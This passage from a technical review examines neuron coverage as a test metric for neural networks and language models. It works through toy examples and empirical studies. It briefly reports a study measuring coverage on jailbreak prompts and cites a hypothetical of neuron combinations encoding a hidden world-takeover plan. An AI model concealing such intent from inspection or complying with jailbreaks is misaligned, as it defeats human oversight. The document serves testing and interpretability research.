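| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The model that Tigges and colleagues chose also looks sparser than it is. Besides the experts that the router selects, each layer has a shared expert that always runs, which they left untouched. If we include its 512 neurons, they kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or 18% instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, which is more efficient, and needed to keep 12% for the same rise in loss.

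Routing can also make neurons look more specialized. If a router sent only French text to an expert, a neuron that responds to any verb would look like a detector of French verbs. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting of tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent specialization came from the sorting. The researchers have not repeated this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

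None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main function. If each neuron has a narrow function, a model may well need more of them to describe each token. The study counts how many neurons work together, while Cammarata's audit examines what each one does. Testing the 90% figure would require independent raters to label neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

### Common ground

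The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and Cammarata estimates that about a tenth of poles have more than one job or no known job. On the other side, inneratom-ai credits Arora's group with showing that circuits built from neurons can be small and accurate. It also found that larger models in all four dense families need a smaller share of their neurons. Nanda accepts that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does.

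No one in the dispute claims that a model stores each fact in its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read the fact from them, but only by looking at several together. Cammarata, too, wants to study how neurons connect and what flows between them. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he calls whether neurons have single meanings "almost the wrong question" and prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

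Nanda still worries about such combinations. Hindustan Times explains that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan.

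## Can tests activate every neuron and still miss most behaviors?

Tests can activate every neuron in a layer and still miss most of what the layer does, because later neurons respond to combinations of activations. This can happen even if each neuron is labeled accurately. Four neurons are enough to show how.

### Four neurons and six features

Take a layer of four neurons that represents six features. Each feature turns on a different pair of neurons, with an activation of 1 each, and leaves the other two at 0. A later part of the system computes

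score = a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄

and acts if the score exceeds 1. The action could be anything with consequences, such as blocking a payment.

| The feature turns on neurons | Activations | Score | Does the system act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | no |
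| 2 and 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −2 | no |

A tester who tries only {1, 2} and {3, 4} gets 100% neuron coverage at any threshold from 0 up to 1, but never sees the system act. The feature on {1, 3} would trigger the action, but adding it to the tests would not raise coverage, because the tests already activate both of its neurons. Requiring every neuron to be off at least once would not help either, because each neuron is already off in one of the two tests.

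Choosing tests for their coverage doesn't improve the odds of finding the action here. Three pairs of features cover all four neurons, and one of those pairs includes {1, 3}, so a tester who picks among them at random finds the action a third of the time. A tester who ignores coverage and picks any two of the six features at random has the same chance.

### Larger layers

The gap grows quickly with the size of the layer. Suppose a layer has m neurons and each feature turns on k of them. If the tests use features with no neurons in common, m/k tests cover the whole layer, while the number of possible patterns is C(m, k), the number of ways to choose k neurons out of m:

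| Neurons (m) | On per feature (k) | Tests that can suffice | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | about 75 million |
| 512 | 8 | 64 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Tests that are not arranged so neatly will overlap. If each test activated 8 of the 512 neurons at random, covering every neuron would take about 430 tests on average, which is still a negligible share of the possible patterns.

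Full coverage can take just as few tests in a real network. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) covered every neuron of the digit reader LeNet-1 with two images at a threshold of 0, because most of its neurons are on for most images. They then found many more images on which similar networks disagreed. LeNet-1 does not have the sparse patterns of the example, so this result is little evidence of how many patterns matter.

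### Possible patterns and learned features

No network could learn a separate feature for each of the 1.1 × 10¹⁷ possible patterns. Many of the patterns are nearly identical. For instance, the pattern of neurons 1 to 8 shares seven neurons with the pattern of neurons 1 to 7 and 9, so two features with these patterns would interfere badly.

We can estimate how much this matters by limiting the overlap. If two patterns may share at most three of their eight neurons, no group of four neurons can belong to both. The layer has about 2.8 billion groups of four, and each pattern contains 70 of them, so at most about 40 million patterns are possible. If two patterns may share only one neuron, the same argument with pairs allows at most 4,672. The 64 tests would then reach at least 1.4% of the patterns, far more than before, but nearly all would still be untested.

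In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas. They found that each part of a formula had its own code in the network, a set of neurons that overlaps with other sets. Accuracy broke down as the formulas grew, and Adler et al. attribute this to a limit on how many codes fit into a layer.

The network described earlier, which learned shared codes for 100 features with 5 to 7 of its 50 neurons in each code, is a good case for comparing coverage with learned features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) checked that the codes determine the output by placing the activations that one feature produced on the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. For every pair they tried, the network's strongest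 output was then the second feature, so which neurons were active mattered more than how strongly they were active.

Suppose a tester turns on one feature at a time in this network, always with a positive value. After 30 randomly chosen features, fewer than one of the 50 neurons would remain uncovered on average, but 70 of the 100 features would still be untested. This gap between neuron coverage and feature coverage is much smaller than the number of possible patterns suggests, though it is large enough to make full neuron coverage a poor reason to stop testing.

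### When each combination has its own detector

Whether coverage fails depends on how the next layer uses the activations. In the four-neuron example, suppose the next layer has a detector neuron for every pair, which computes

ReLU(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1)

and is on only when both neurons are fully active. The tests on {1, 2} and {3, 4} turn on two of the six detectors, so coverage over both layers is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The tester sees four uncovered detectors and can cover the one for {1, 3} only by testing the feature that triggers the action. With this design, neuron coverage gives exactly the warning it should.

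An output neuron can also serve as a detector. If the system acts through a neuron that computes ReLU(score − 1), that neuron stays uncovered until somebody tests {1, 3}. But this works only because a single feature triggers the action. With two more neurons and a score of a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + a₅ − a₆, the features {1, 3}, {1, 5} and {3, 5} all trigger it. Tests on {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5, 6} then cover all six neurons and the output neuron but leave {1, 5} and {3, 5} untested.

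The argument against neuron coverage therefore depends on networks that read combinations without giving each one its own neuron. There is good reason to expect such networks, because a separate neuron for each combination takes so many neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call one detector per pair the naive solution. It takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m inputs, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs. They prove that when few inputs are active at once, the design described earlier, in which pairs share neurons, needs only on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, where ε is the permitted error. This is far fewer when m is large, but for 1,000 inputs (ln 1,000)⁸ alone is about 5 million, so the guarantee improves on one neuron per pair only for much larger m.

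However, training can produce shared solutions in smaller networks. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs. The networks usually had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron contributed to every output. Even networks with 4,950 neurons, enough for one detector per pair, did not learn separate detectors.

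Each neuron in these networks gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons thus fall into four groups according to their weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, the groups respond as follows:

| Active inputs | Both weights positive (A) | Both negative (B) | Only the first positive (C) | Only the second positive (D) | 4 × (A + B − C − D) |
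|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| the first | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column equals the AND of the two inputs, even though no group is on only when both inputs are. Like the score in the four-neuron example, it adds two terms and subtracts two. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group.

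With these weights, a test with three active inputs turns on about 42% of the neurons, those that give all three inputs a positive weight. Thirteen such tests, each with different inputs, would leave fewer than one of the 1,000 neurons uncovered on average but would try only 39 of the 4,950 pairs. A tester who also counted outputs would notice the gap, because the training task had one output for each pair. Newgas treats these outputs as a stand-in for later layers that use the results, and those layers need not have a neuron for each pair. The solution also depends on sparsity. With ten or more inputs active at once, training began to favor cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

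The codes that Adler and colleagues found are partway between dedicated detectors and full sharing. In one of their illustrations, neurons 4 and 10 both compute x₃ AND x₆. If a second AND used neuron 4 and a third used neuron 10, tests of those two ANDs would cover both neurons without ever activating x₃ and x₆ together.

### Neurons with one job each

Sharing neurons among features is not necessary for the failure. Suppose the four neurons belong to an email filter and each has one clear job:

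- Neuron 1 detects a request for money.
- Neuron 2 detects a valid order number.
- Neuron 3 detects urgent language.
- Neuron 4 detects a known sender.

The filter uses the same score and blocks any email that scores above 1. A request for money with an order number scores 0, and so does an urgent email from a known sender. Together, these two emails activate all four neurons. An urgent request for money scores 2, so the filter blocks it, whether it is a fraud or a real request from a relative with a new address. Testing the neurons one at a time would also miss this behavior, because no single neuron produces a score above 1.

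A tester who recorded the scores could have predicted the result, since neurons 1 and 3 each add 1, but neuron coverage discards the scores. In a deeper network, even the scores may not be enough to predict the result, because one neuron's effect on the output can depend on which others are active.

With 1,000 such neurons, a tester could turn on each one separately in 1,000 tests and leave all 499,500 pairs untested. At one test per second, testing every pair would take less than six days, assuming the tester could find an input for each pair and knew the right answer. Testing all 166 million groups of three would take more than five years. For the roughly 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B, which Cammarata audited, testing every pair would take about 40,000 years.

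Most of these pairs probably don't matter. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable readout can recover the AND of any two inputs from a wide enough layer, even one with random weights, as long as few inputs are active. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that the network may not use a combination that can be read from its activations. The number of pairs is only an upper limit on the number of pairwise interactions, and a tester who knows only that every neuron has been active can't tell which pairs affect the output.

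This is why Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks, reported by Hindustan Times, is a problem for coverage as well as for labels. A picture of a cat's face covers the first neuron and a picture of a sock covers the second, but no coverage rule for single neurons requires a picture with both. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has found such a plan in a network, but it shows that a neuron can be harmless in every test of its individual function and still matter in combination with others.

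Researchers at OpenAI and Google found that an image classifier treats noodles as evidence that a pan is a wok rather than a frying pan. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of a frying pan image fooled the classifier 45% of the time. Ordinary test pictures can easily include frying pans and, separately, woks full of noodles, so they could activate the neurons for both without showing a frying pan with noodles. The researchers found the mistake by visualizing what many neurons represent jointly.

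### Counting pairs of neurons

An obvious remedy is to count combinations of neurons. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) borrow this idea from tests of software settings, where most faults involve only a few settings at once. For every two neurons in a layer, they count how many of the four on/off combinations the tests have produced. In the four-neuron example, the tests on {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce 12 of the 24 combinations, so coverage falls from 100% to 50%. Full coverage would require testing the feature on {1, 3}.

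Sekhon and Fleming measure coverage over groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. On three small digit-recognition networks, 550 generated images reached an average of 98.5% neuron coverage but only 31% on this measure. Some of the missing combinations may be impossible for any image to produce, so better tests might not close the whole gap.

Covering every pair of neurons is not enough if a behavior depends on more than two. In the layer of 512 with eight neurons per feature, each test turns on 28 pairs, so covering all 130,816 pairs takes at least 4,672 tests. Those tests would still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible eight-neuron patterns. Covering larger groups soon becomes impractical, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that counting neuron combinations can already take a lot of computation for large models. Faults in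 ordinary software tend to involve only a few settings, but there is no evidence that faults in networks involve similarly few neurons.

### What superposition adds

The two emails together contain all four of the email filter's features, and only the combinations are missing, whereas in the original four-neuron example, four of the six features never occur. When every feature has its own neuron, full coverage at a suitable threshold shows that the tests have included each feature at least once, but it doesn't show this when features are in superposition.

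Coverage can also miss features that are not in superposition. In the earlier example, where "this text is in French" and "this text is a question" have perpendicular directions, a French statement produces activations of 0.8 and 0.6. That one test covers both neurons at a threshold of 0, even though it contains no question.

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much superposition, rotated directions and other causes each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, neuron coverage should be a better guide to which features the tests include than the theory of superposition suggests. It still wouldn't show whether the tests combine those features.

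### Coverage from weak activations

A test can also raise coverage while exercising almost nothing. An input that gives each of the four neurons an activation of 0.01 covers the whole layer at a threshold of 0, even though it produces a score of 0 and resembles none of the six features.

Much the same can happen in the trained network with 50 neurons and 100 features, which should output each feature's value if positive and zero if negative. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that each feature has a weight of about 0.34 to the neurons in its code and about −0.02 to all the others, and that the neurons have no bias. If a tester sets one feature to −1 and the rest to 0, the neurons in its code receive about −0.34 and stay off, while the others receive about 0.02 and turn on.

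By these averages, one negative feature covers about 44 of the 50 neurons at a threshold of 0, and a second negative feature with a separate code covers the rest. The correct output is zero in both tests, so the tester reaches full coverage without checking any positive values, the only ones the network has to reproduce.

In this network, a threshold of 0.1 would exclude the weak activations without excluding a feature at full strength. That threshold is easy to choose because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out what the weights do. In most networks, the tester does not know which activations are too weak to matter, and no single threshold is right for every neuron because each neuron's scale is arbitrary. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of expert activations with only a small rise in average loss, which suggests that a low threshold would count many activations that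 contribute little.

### Why low coverage is more informative than high coverage

A neuron that stays off in every test is much better evidence about which features the tests contained than one that turns on. If a feature always turns on a certain set of neurons, and one of them stayed off in every test, then no test contained the feature. But if they all turned on, the tests may still have missed the feature, because other features can turn on the same neurons.

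In the layer of 512 neurons, each neuron belongs to one in 64 of the possible patterns. If the tests leave one neuron uncovered, they have missed about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ patterns. The next test might cover that neuron, but it would try only one of those patterns. In the network with 100 learned features, each neuron helps represent at least ten. If a tester turns on one feature at a time with positive values and a neuron stays off, at least ten features remain untested. Once the neuron turns on, the tester may have tried only one of them.

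When tests leave a neuron uncovered, the tester can look for an input that turns it on and check what the network does with that input. The tests may still be adequate, because some neurons stay off for every realistic input, and a neuron can miss a positive threshold only because its activations are on a small scale. Once a neuron is covered, the tester has no such starting point, even though the tests may have missed most of the features and combinations it takes part in.

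## Does higher neuron coverage go with better testing?

Early experiments suggested that it does, but most later ones that compared test sets of equal size found a weak or negative relationship. In language models, coverage rises as the tests become more varied, but it barely separates texts the model gets wrong from other unusual texts. We would expect these results if features are spread over shared neurons, but several simpler explanations also fit, and the experiments so far do not rule them out.

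### Early results and the size of the test set

Pei and colleagues found that aiming for higher neuron coverage tended to make their test inputs more diverse, according to *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Sun and colleagues generated tests to satisfy criteria they had adapted from MC/DC and found adversarial examples among them, which they took as a sign that the criteria help testers find faults. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues instead added adversarial examples to an ordinary test set and found that most of their coverage scores went up.

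However, adding inputs of any kind can raise coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured the k-multisection coverage of ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs. A set of 5,000 ordinary test images reached 58.5% coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

They then kept the size of the test sets fixed and used nine pairs of networks and datasets, covering digits, photographs, steering and spoken words. For each pair and each suitable way of making adversarial inputs, they drew 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random mix of ordinary and adversarial ones. They measured the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

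Across the 29 combinations of pair and method, the correlations for the original neuron coverage, with a threshold of 0.5, ranged from −0.86 to 0.34, below the 0.4 that Chen and colleagues call moderate. For k-multisection coverage, one correlation reached that level and 13 were negative and significant. Results were similar for sets of 100 or 500 inputs.

Some measures did better. Strong activation coverage, which counts neurons that go above their range on the training data, had at least a moderate correlation in 5 of the 29 combinations. Two of these involved steering networks and images with part of the view blocked. "Surprise coverage" compares a layer's activations on each test with those on the training data, rather than counting covered neurons. One version had at least a moderate correlation for 5 of the 9 pairs. But this measure depends heavily on a cap that the tester must set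 for the most surprising inputs. For the digit reader LeNet-5, lowering the cap to exclude the top tenth reduced the correlation from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. Other researchers have cited the group's later revision of the paper, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), for the positive effects of coverage.

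### Raising coverage on purpose

To test what happens when testers aim for coverage directly, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a penalty for uneven activations within a layer to two standard methods for making adversarial examples. The penalty pushes more neurons over the coverage threshold. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including four that read digits, two that classify photographs and two that steer a car. They treated the share of altered images that a network got wrong as a measure of the test set's ability to detect defects.

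They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and this share, one for each combination of network, method and threshold. Only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic according to automatic scores (44 of 64 correlations). In 21 of 64 cases, higher coverage went with more lopsided predictions, meaning that the network favored a few classes even though the set had equally many images of each.

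This is good evidence against using coverage as a target, at least with this method. It is weaker evidence about whether the better of two existing test sets will have the higher coverage, because the penalty gives the search a second goal, which will often make it worse at finding errors. The average share of wrong answers was 65% without the penalty, 53% with a small one and 35% with the largest. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

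*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended a study by Shenao Yan and others, using nine models and four datasets. The researchers compared a coverage-guided tool that alters images to find failures with methods that calculate adversarial changes from the network's gradients (how its error changes with each pixel). The gradient methods found more failures. When they retrained models on sets with increasing coverage, the models' quality, which the researchers judged mainly by resistance to adversarial examples, did not improve steadily.

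Their most informative comparison used only images from the coverage-guided tool. They retrained some models on images that had raised coverage and others on images that had not, and found no significant difference in quality. Li and colleagues suspected that the tool's way of searching for images explained the early successes, but it cannot account for this result because both sets of images came from the same tool.

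The coverage-guided tool did find different failures from the gradient methods. Training on examples from either one did not fix the failures found by the other. Yan's group had attributed this difference to rotation and blurring, which only the coverage-guided tool used. But the tool's failures remained hard to fix even when Yang and colleagues restricted it to simpler changes, such as small shifts in pixel values. The tool may therefore be a useful addition to other methods, though it is unclear how much of the difference is due to coverage.

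### Four questions about language models

Most of this work concerned image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its main results are for BERT, which classifies text; T5, which turns one text into another; and Llama-2, which writes text one token at a time. These models have 110 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks included sorting news, judging the sentiment of reviews, translating and summarizing.

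They counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks as neurons, along with the activations inside those blocks. Many of the counted neurons are therefore entries in a block's output vector, which makes the results less informative about individual neurons. Arora and colleagues criticized the same choice in interpretability work.

The first question was whether coverage reveals errors. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 altered versions that the model still got right ("noise") or 5,000 altered versions that it got wrong. Comparing the two increases separates the effect of an error from the effect of a larger test set. In percentage points, coverage rose by:

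| Type of model | Neuron coverage at 0.75: noise | Neuron coverage at 0.75: errors | Boundary coverage: noise | Boundary coverage: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes text (such as Llama-2) | 1.9 | 4.1 | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Reads text (such as BERT) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Does both (such as T5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 20.8 | 19.9 |

Averaged over all measures and settings, the errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the noise did. Most of the increase therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not the model misread them. The exception was in the models that write text, where the errors raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 about twice as much as the noise did, a statistically significant difference. Most people now use this type of model, so the exception is worth testing separately on larger models. Even with these models, a tester who saw coverage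 rise by four points could not tell whether the new texts contained errors or there were just more of them.

Next, Ren and colleagues asked whether coverage reflects the diversity of a test set. They compared three sets: 5,000 different texts, 5,000 slightly altered copies of a few texts, and a larger set of such copies. They expected coverage to be highest for the varied texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification and 18 of 22 on translation and summarizing. For Llama-2 on classification, neuron coverage at 0.75 was 37.1% for the varied texts, 31.3% for the larger set of copies and 28.4% for the smaller one.

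These distinctions are easy to make, and counting the different words in each set would probably give the same ranking without running the model. The larger set of copies also unsurprisingly scores higher than the smaller one, since a measure that counts what tests have reached tends to rise with more tests. Ren and colleagues took the design from an earlier study of layer-wide coverage, and Kim and colleagues have questioned that study's assumptions about how the test sets should rank.

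Ren and colleagues' third question was about fairness, by which they mean a balanced mix of categories. They compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 divided equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 comparisons. For BERT, doubling the number of texts raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 59.0% to 67.5%, and splitting the 5,000 texts between two categories raised it to 83.0%. The second comparison is more convincing because both sets have 5,000 texts. A tester could use coverage to notice that a test set lacks a whole category, but a tester who has category labels can just count them.

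The last question was whether coverage can guide the search for new tests. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program made random changes such as replacing words with synonyms. In the guided versions, it kept any text that raised coverage and altered it further. Each version generated 10,000 texts:

| How the program chose texts to alter further | Texts that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| No coverage guidance | 1,589 |
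| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 |

The gain of 15 texts from ordinary neuron coverage is well within what chance would produce. Combining the three measures increased the number of failures by 29%. In translation and summarizing, the models' BLEU score, which reflects how closely an output matches a reference text, fell by 10.7% when all three measures guided the changes and by 7.1% without guidance.

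Coverage may not account for all of these gains. The unguided program altered only the original texts, whereas the guided ones could alter a text repeatedly, and a text with several changes is more likely to cause a model to make an error. Using three measures also returns more altered texts to the queue. A fairer comparison would return the same number of texts at random. It would also give each program the same computing time, because the guided search with all three measures took more than two hours on the translation and summarizing tasks.

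Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage is useful for judging simple kinds of diversity but gives little real help in finding errors. Their results support the claim about errors better than the claim about diversity, because the diversity tests were so easy.

### Why a language model's coverage fills up

An image produces one activation per neuron in a simple network, but a text produces one per neuron for each token, so testers have to decide how to combine a neuron's activations across tokens. The obvious extension of neuron coverage is to take the maximum, so that a neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold on any token of any text.

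Coverage then fills up very quickly. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold on a share p of tokens. If the tokens were independent, n tokens would cover it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's influence begins to concentrate roughly at the threshold it exceeds on 3% of tokens. With that threshold, a text of 100 independent tokens would cover about 95% of the neurons. Coverage would rise more slowly with real tokens, which are not independent. For example, a neuron for Colorado may not exceed its threshold until a text mentions the state. But even a neuron that exceeds its threshold on only one token in 10,000 would almost certainly be covered after 5,000 texts of 20 tokens each.

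Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens of a text instead. This slows the process without preventing it. With the 5,000 original classification texts, neuron coverage was:

| Model | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 99.9% | 83.0% |
| T5 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 37.1% |

At a threshold of 0.25, all of BERT's neurons are already covered, so more tests can't raise its score. Image networks can reach high coverage with far fewer tests. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, 100 unaltered images covered an average of 86% of neurons across the eight networks at a threshold of 0, but only 23% at 0.2 and 1.2% at 0.75.

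Averaging, however, can hide strong activations that occur on only a few tokens. If a neuron has an activation of 8 on one of 20 tokens and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.4, so it counts as uncovered at a threshold of 0.5. Another neuron with an activation of 0.6 on every token counts as covered. If neurons matter most when they are strongly active, the average can miss the events a tester would want to count. Using the maximum includes those events, but coverage soon reaches its ceiling and further tests can't raise it.

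### Ordinary and jailbreak queries

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) measured activations only at the last token of each query, so they didn't have to combine measurements across tokens. They compared ordinary queries with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They used four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters and chose a different threshold for each.

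They began with 1,500 ordinary queries. Adding 500 paraphrases of queries already in the set raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 3.2% of its original value on average, while adding 500 jailbreaks raised it by 15.2%. To keep the size of the set fixed, they also replaced 500 of the ordinary queries instead of adding to them. The changes in coverage, again relative to the original value, were:

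| Model | Attention: paraphrases | Attention: harmful requests | Attention: jailbreaks | Feed-forward: paraphrases | Feed-forward: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | −2.2% | −0.2% | +5.0% | −7.6% | −1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −4.9% | +4.0% | +14.5% | −2.9% | +1.1% |
| Pythia-12B | −5.1% | −1.1% | +18.0% | −3.2% | −1.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | −4.0% | −3.1% | +5.2% | −0.6% | +0.5% |

In the attention layers, the sets with jailbreaks had higher coverage for every model, although they contained no more queries than the original set. This is the clearest case of coverage reflecting something that matters to a tester. In the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons that most interpretability researchers study, the advantage over ordinary queries nearly disappeared, with coverage slightly higher for two models and slightly lower for two. One reason may be that coverage there was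 already high, at 93% for Pythia-12B.

It is less clear why jailbreaks raise coverage. Getting past safety training does not seem to explain it, because OPT-125M and Pythia-12B have no such training, and Pythia-12B showed the largest effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often use unusual templates and instructions. The ordinary queries also came from a different dataset. Separating the effect of harmful behavior from that of odd wording would require measuring coverage for harmless questions put into the same templates.

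Zhou and colleagues also measured neuron coverage at later tokens, as the models wrote their answers. The gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases did not grow, and it shrank in the three larger models. Measuring more of each text would therefore have taken more computation and made the two kinds of query harder to tell apart.

They also counted the distinct combinations formed by the most active neuron in each layer. In the attention layers of Llama-2, each of the 1,500 ordinary queries produced a different combination. Adding 500 paraphrases raised the count by 33.0%, and adding 500 jailbreaks raised it by 33.3%. When nearly every query produces a new combination, the count mostly reflects the number of queries.

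### What could explain the weak correlations

If features are distributed, tests can cover every neuron without including most features, so coverage should be a poor guide to the faults they find. The experiments agree with this prediction. But coverage could also fail because testers use arbitrary thresholds, judge tests by adversarial inputs, or compare sets in which size hides or imitates the effect of coverage. The main studies controlled for different things:

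| Study | Equal test-set sizes | Several thresholds | Standard of quality other than adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | yes | yes | realism and balance of predictions |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | no, but several range-based measures | errors on ordinary inputs |
| Ren and colleagues | yes, in the main comparisons | yes | diversity and balance of categories |
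| Zhou and colleagues | yes, in half of the comparisons | no | jailbreaks and paraphrases |

The choice of threshold can reverse the relationship between coverage and errors. For one digit-recognition network and one way of making adversarial examples, Harel-Canada and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2, using the same test sets. But a poor threshold can't fully explain coverage's poor results, because k-multisection coverage, which does not depend on a neuron's arbitrary scale, did little better in the study by Chen and colleagues.

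The choice of adversarial inputs matters about as much. For ResNet-20, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between strong activation coverage and the share of adversarial images when they used the fast gradient sign method, a simple technique that changes every pixel by the same amount. With three other techniques, the correlation was between 0.06 and 0.14. They attribute the difference to distance, since the fast gradient sign method does not try to keep an altered image close to the original, and more distant images are more likely to push neurons outside their usual range. In these mixed sets, the correlation mainly shows whether an adversarial image adds more coverage than an ordinary one, not whether coverage helps testers find the mistakes a network makes in normal use.

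Chen and colleagues tested this second question only on sets of ordinary inputs. The correlation between neuron coverage and the share of errors ranged from −0.07 to 0.18 across the nine pairs, and no measure correlated even moderately with the share of errors. They attribute this partly to the small number of errors. LeNet-5 misreads 1.3% of its test digits, so a set of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, and that number varies between sets mostly by chance.

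Holding test-set size fixed makes this problem worse, even when coverage works perfectly. Suppose a network has 100 features, 20 of them faulty, and a separate neuron for each feature, so that coverage counts exactly the features tested. Each test turns on one feature at random. A set of 30 tests will repeat some features, so it covers about 26 neurons and finds about 5 faults. Across many such sets, the correlation between coverage and faults found is only about 0.18, because sets of equal size differ little in coverage, while the number of faulty features they include varies by chance. If the sets instead ranged from 10 to 100 tests, the correlation would be about 0.86.

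A weak correlation among random sets of equal size is therefore no evidence that neurons share features. The correlation also dropped among sets of equal size in the Java programs that Inozemtseva and Holmes studied, where distributed representations could not be the cause. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing images that did and did not raise coverage, but they judge quality mainly by adversarial examples.

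### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate these causes, researchers would need networks whose features and faults they know. They could compare two small networks that perform the same task with 100 features. One would have 100 neurons, each with its own feature. The other would have 50 neurons that share the features, like the network trained with a fourth-power error that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim analyzed. They would train the same 20 faults, each affecting one feature, into both networks. They would then set each neuron's threshold just below its activation when one of its features is fully on.

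The researchers would then compare 30 random tests with 30 tests chosen to maximize coverage. In the first network, the chosen tests would all turn on different features and find 6 faults on average, against 5.2 for random tests. In the second, perhaps a dozen well-chosen tests would cover all 50 neurons. Coverage would give no guidance for choosing the rest, so the 30 tests would find about 5.3 faults, barely more than random tests would. The difference is small, but they could repeat the comparison thousands of times with different tests and faults.

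Each explanation predicts a different result:

- If shared features are the main problem, choosing tests for coverage should help in the first network and barely help in the second.
- If thresholds are the problem, the benefit should appear in both networks with fitted thresholds and shrink in both with a single arbitrary one.
- If adversarial inputs are a misleading standard, coverage should help find the planted faults in both networks but fail to predict how many adversarial examples a test set contains.
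- If the early successes came only from larger test sets, coverage should not help in either network when the number of tests is equal.

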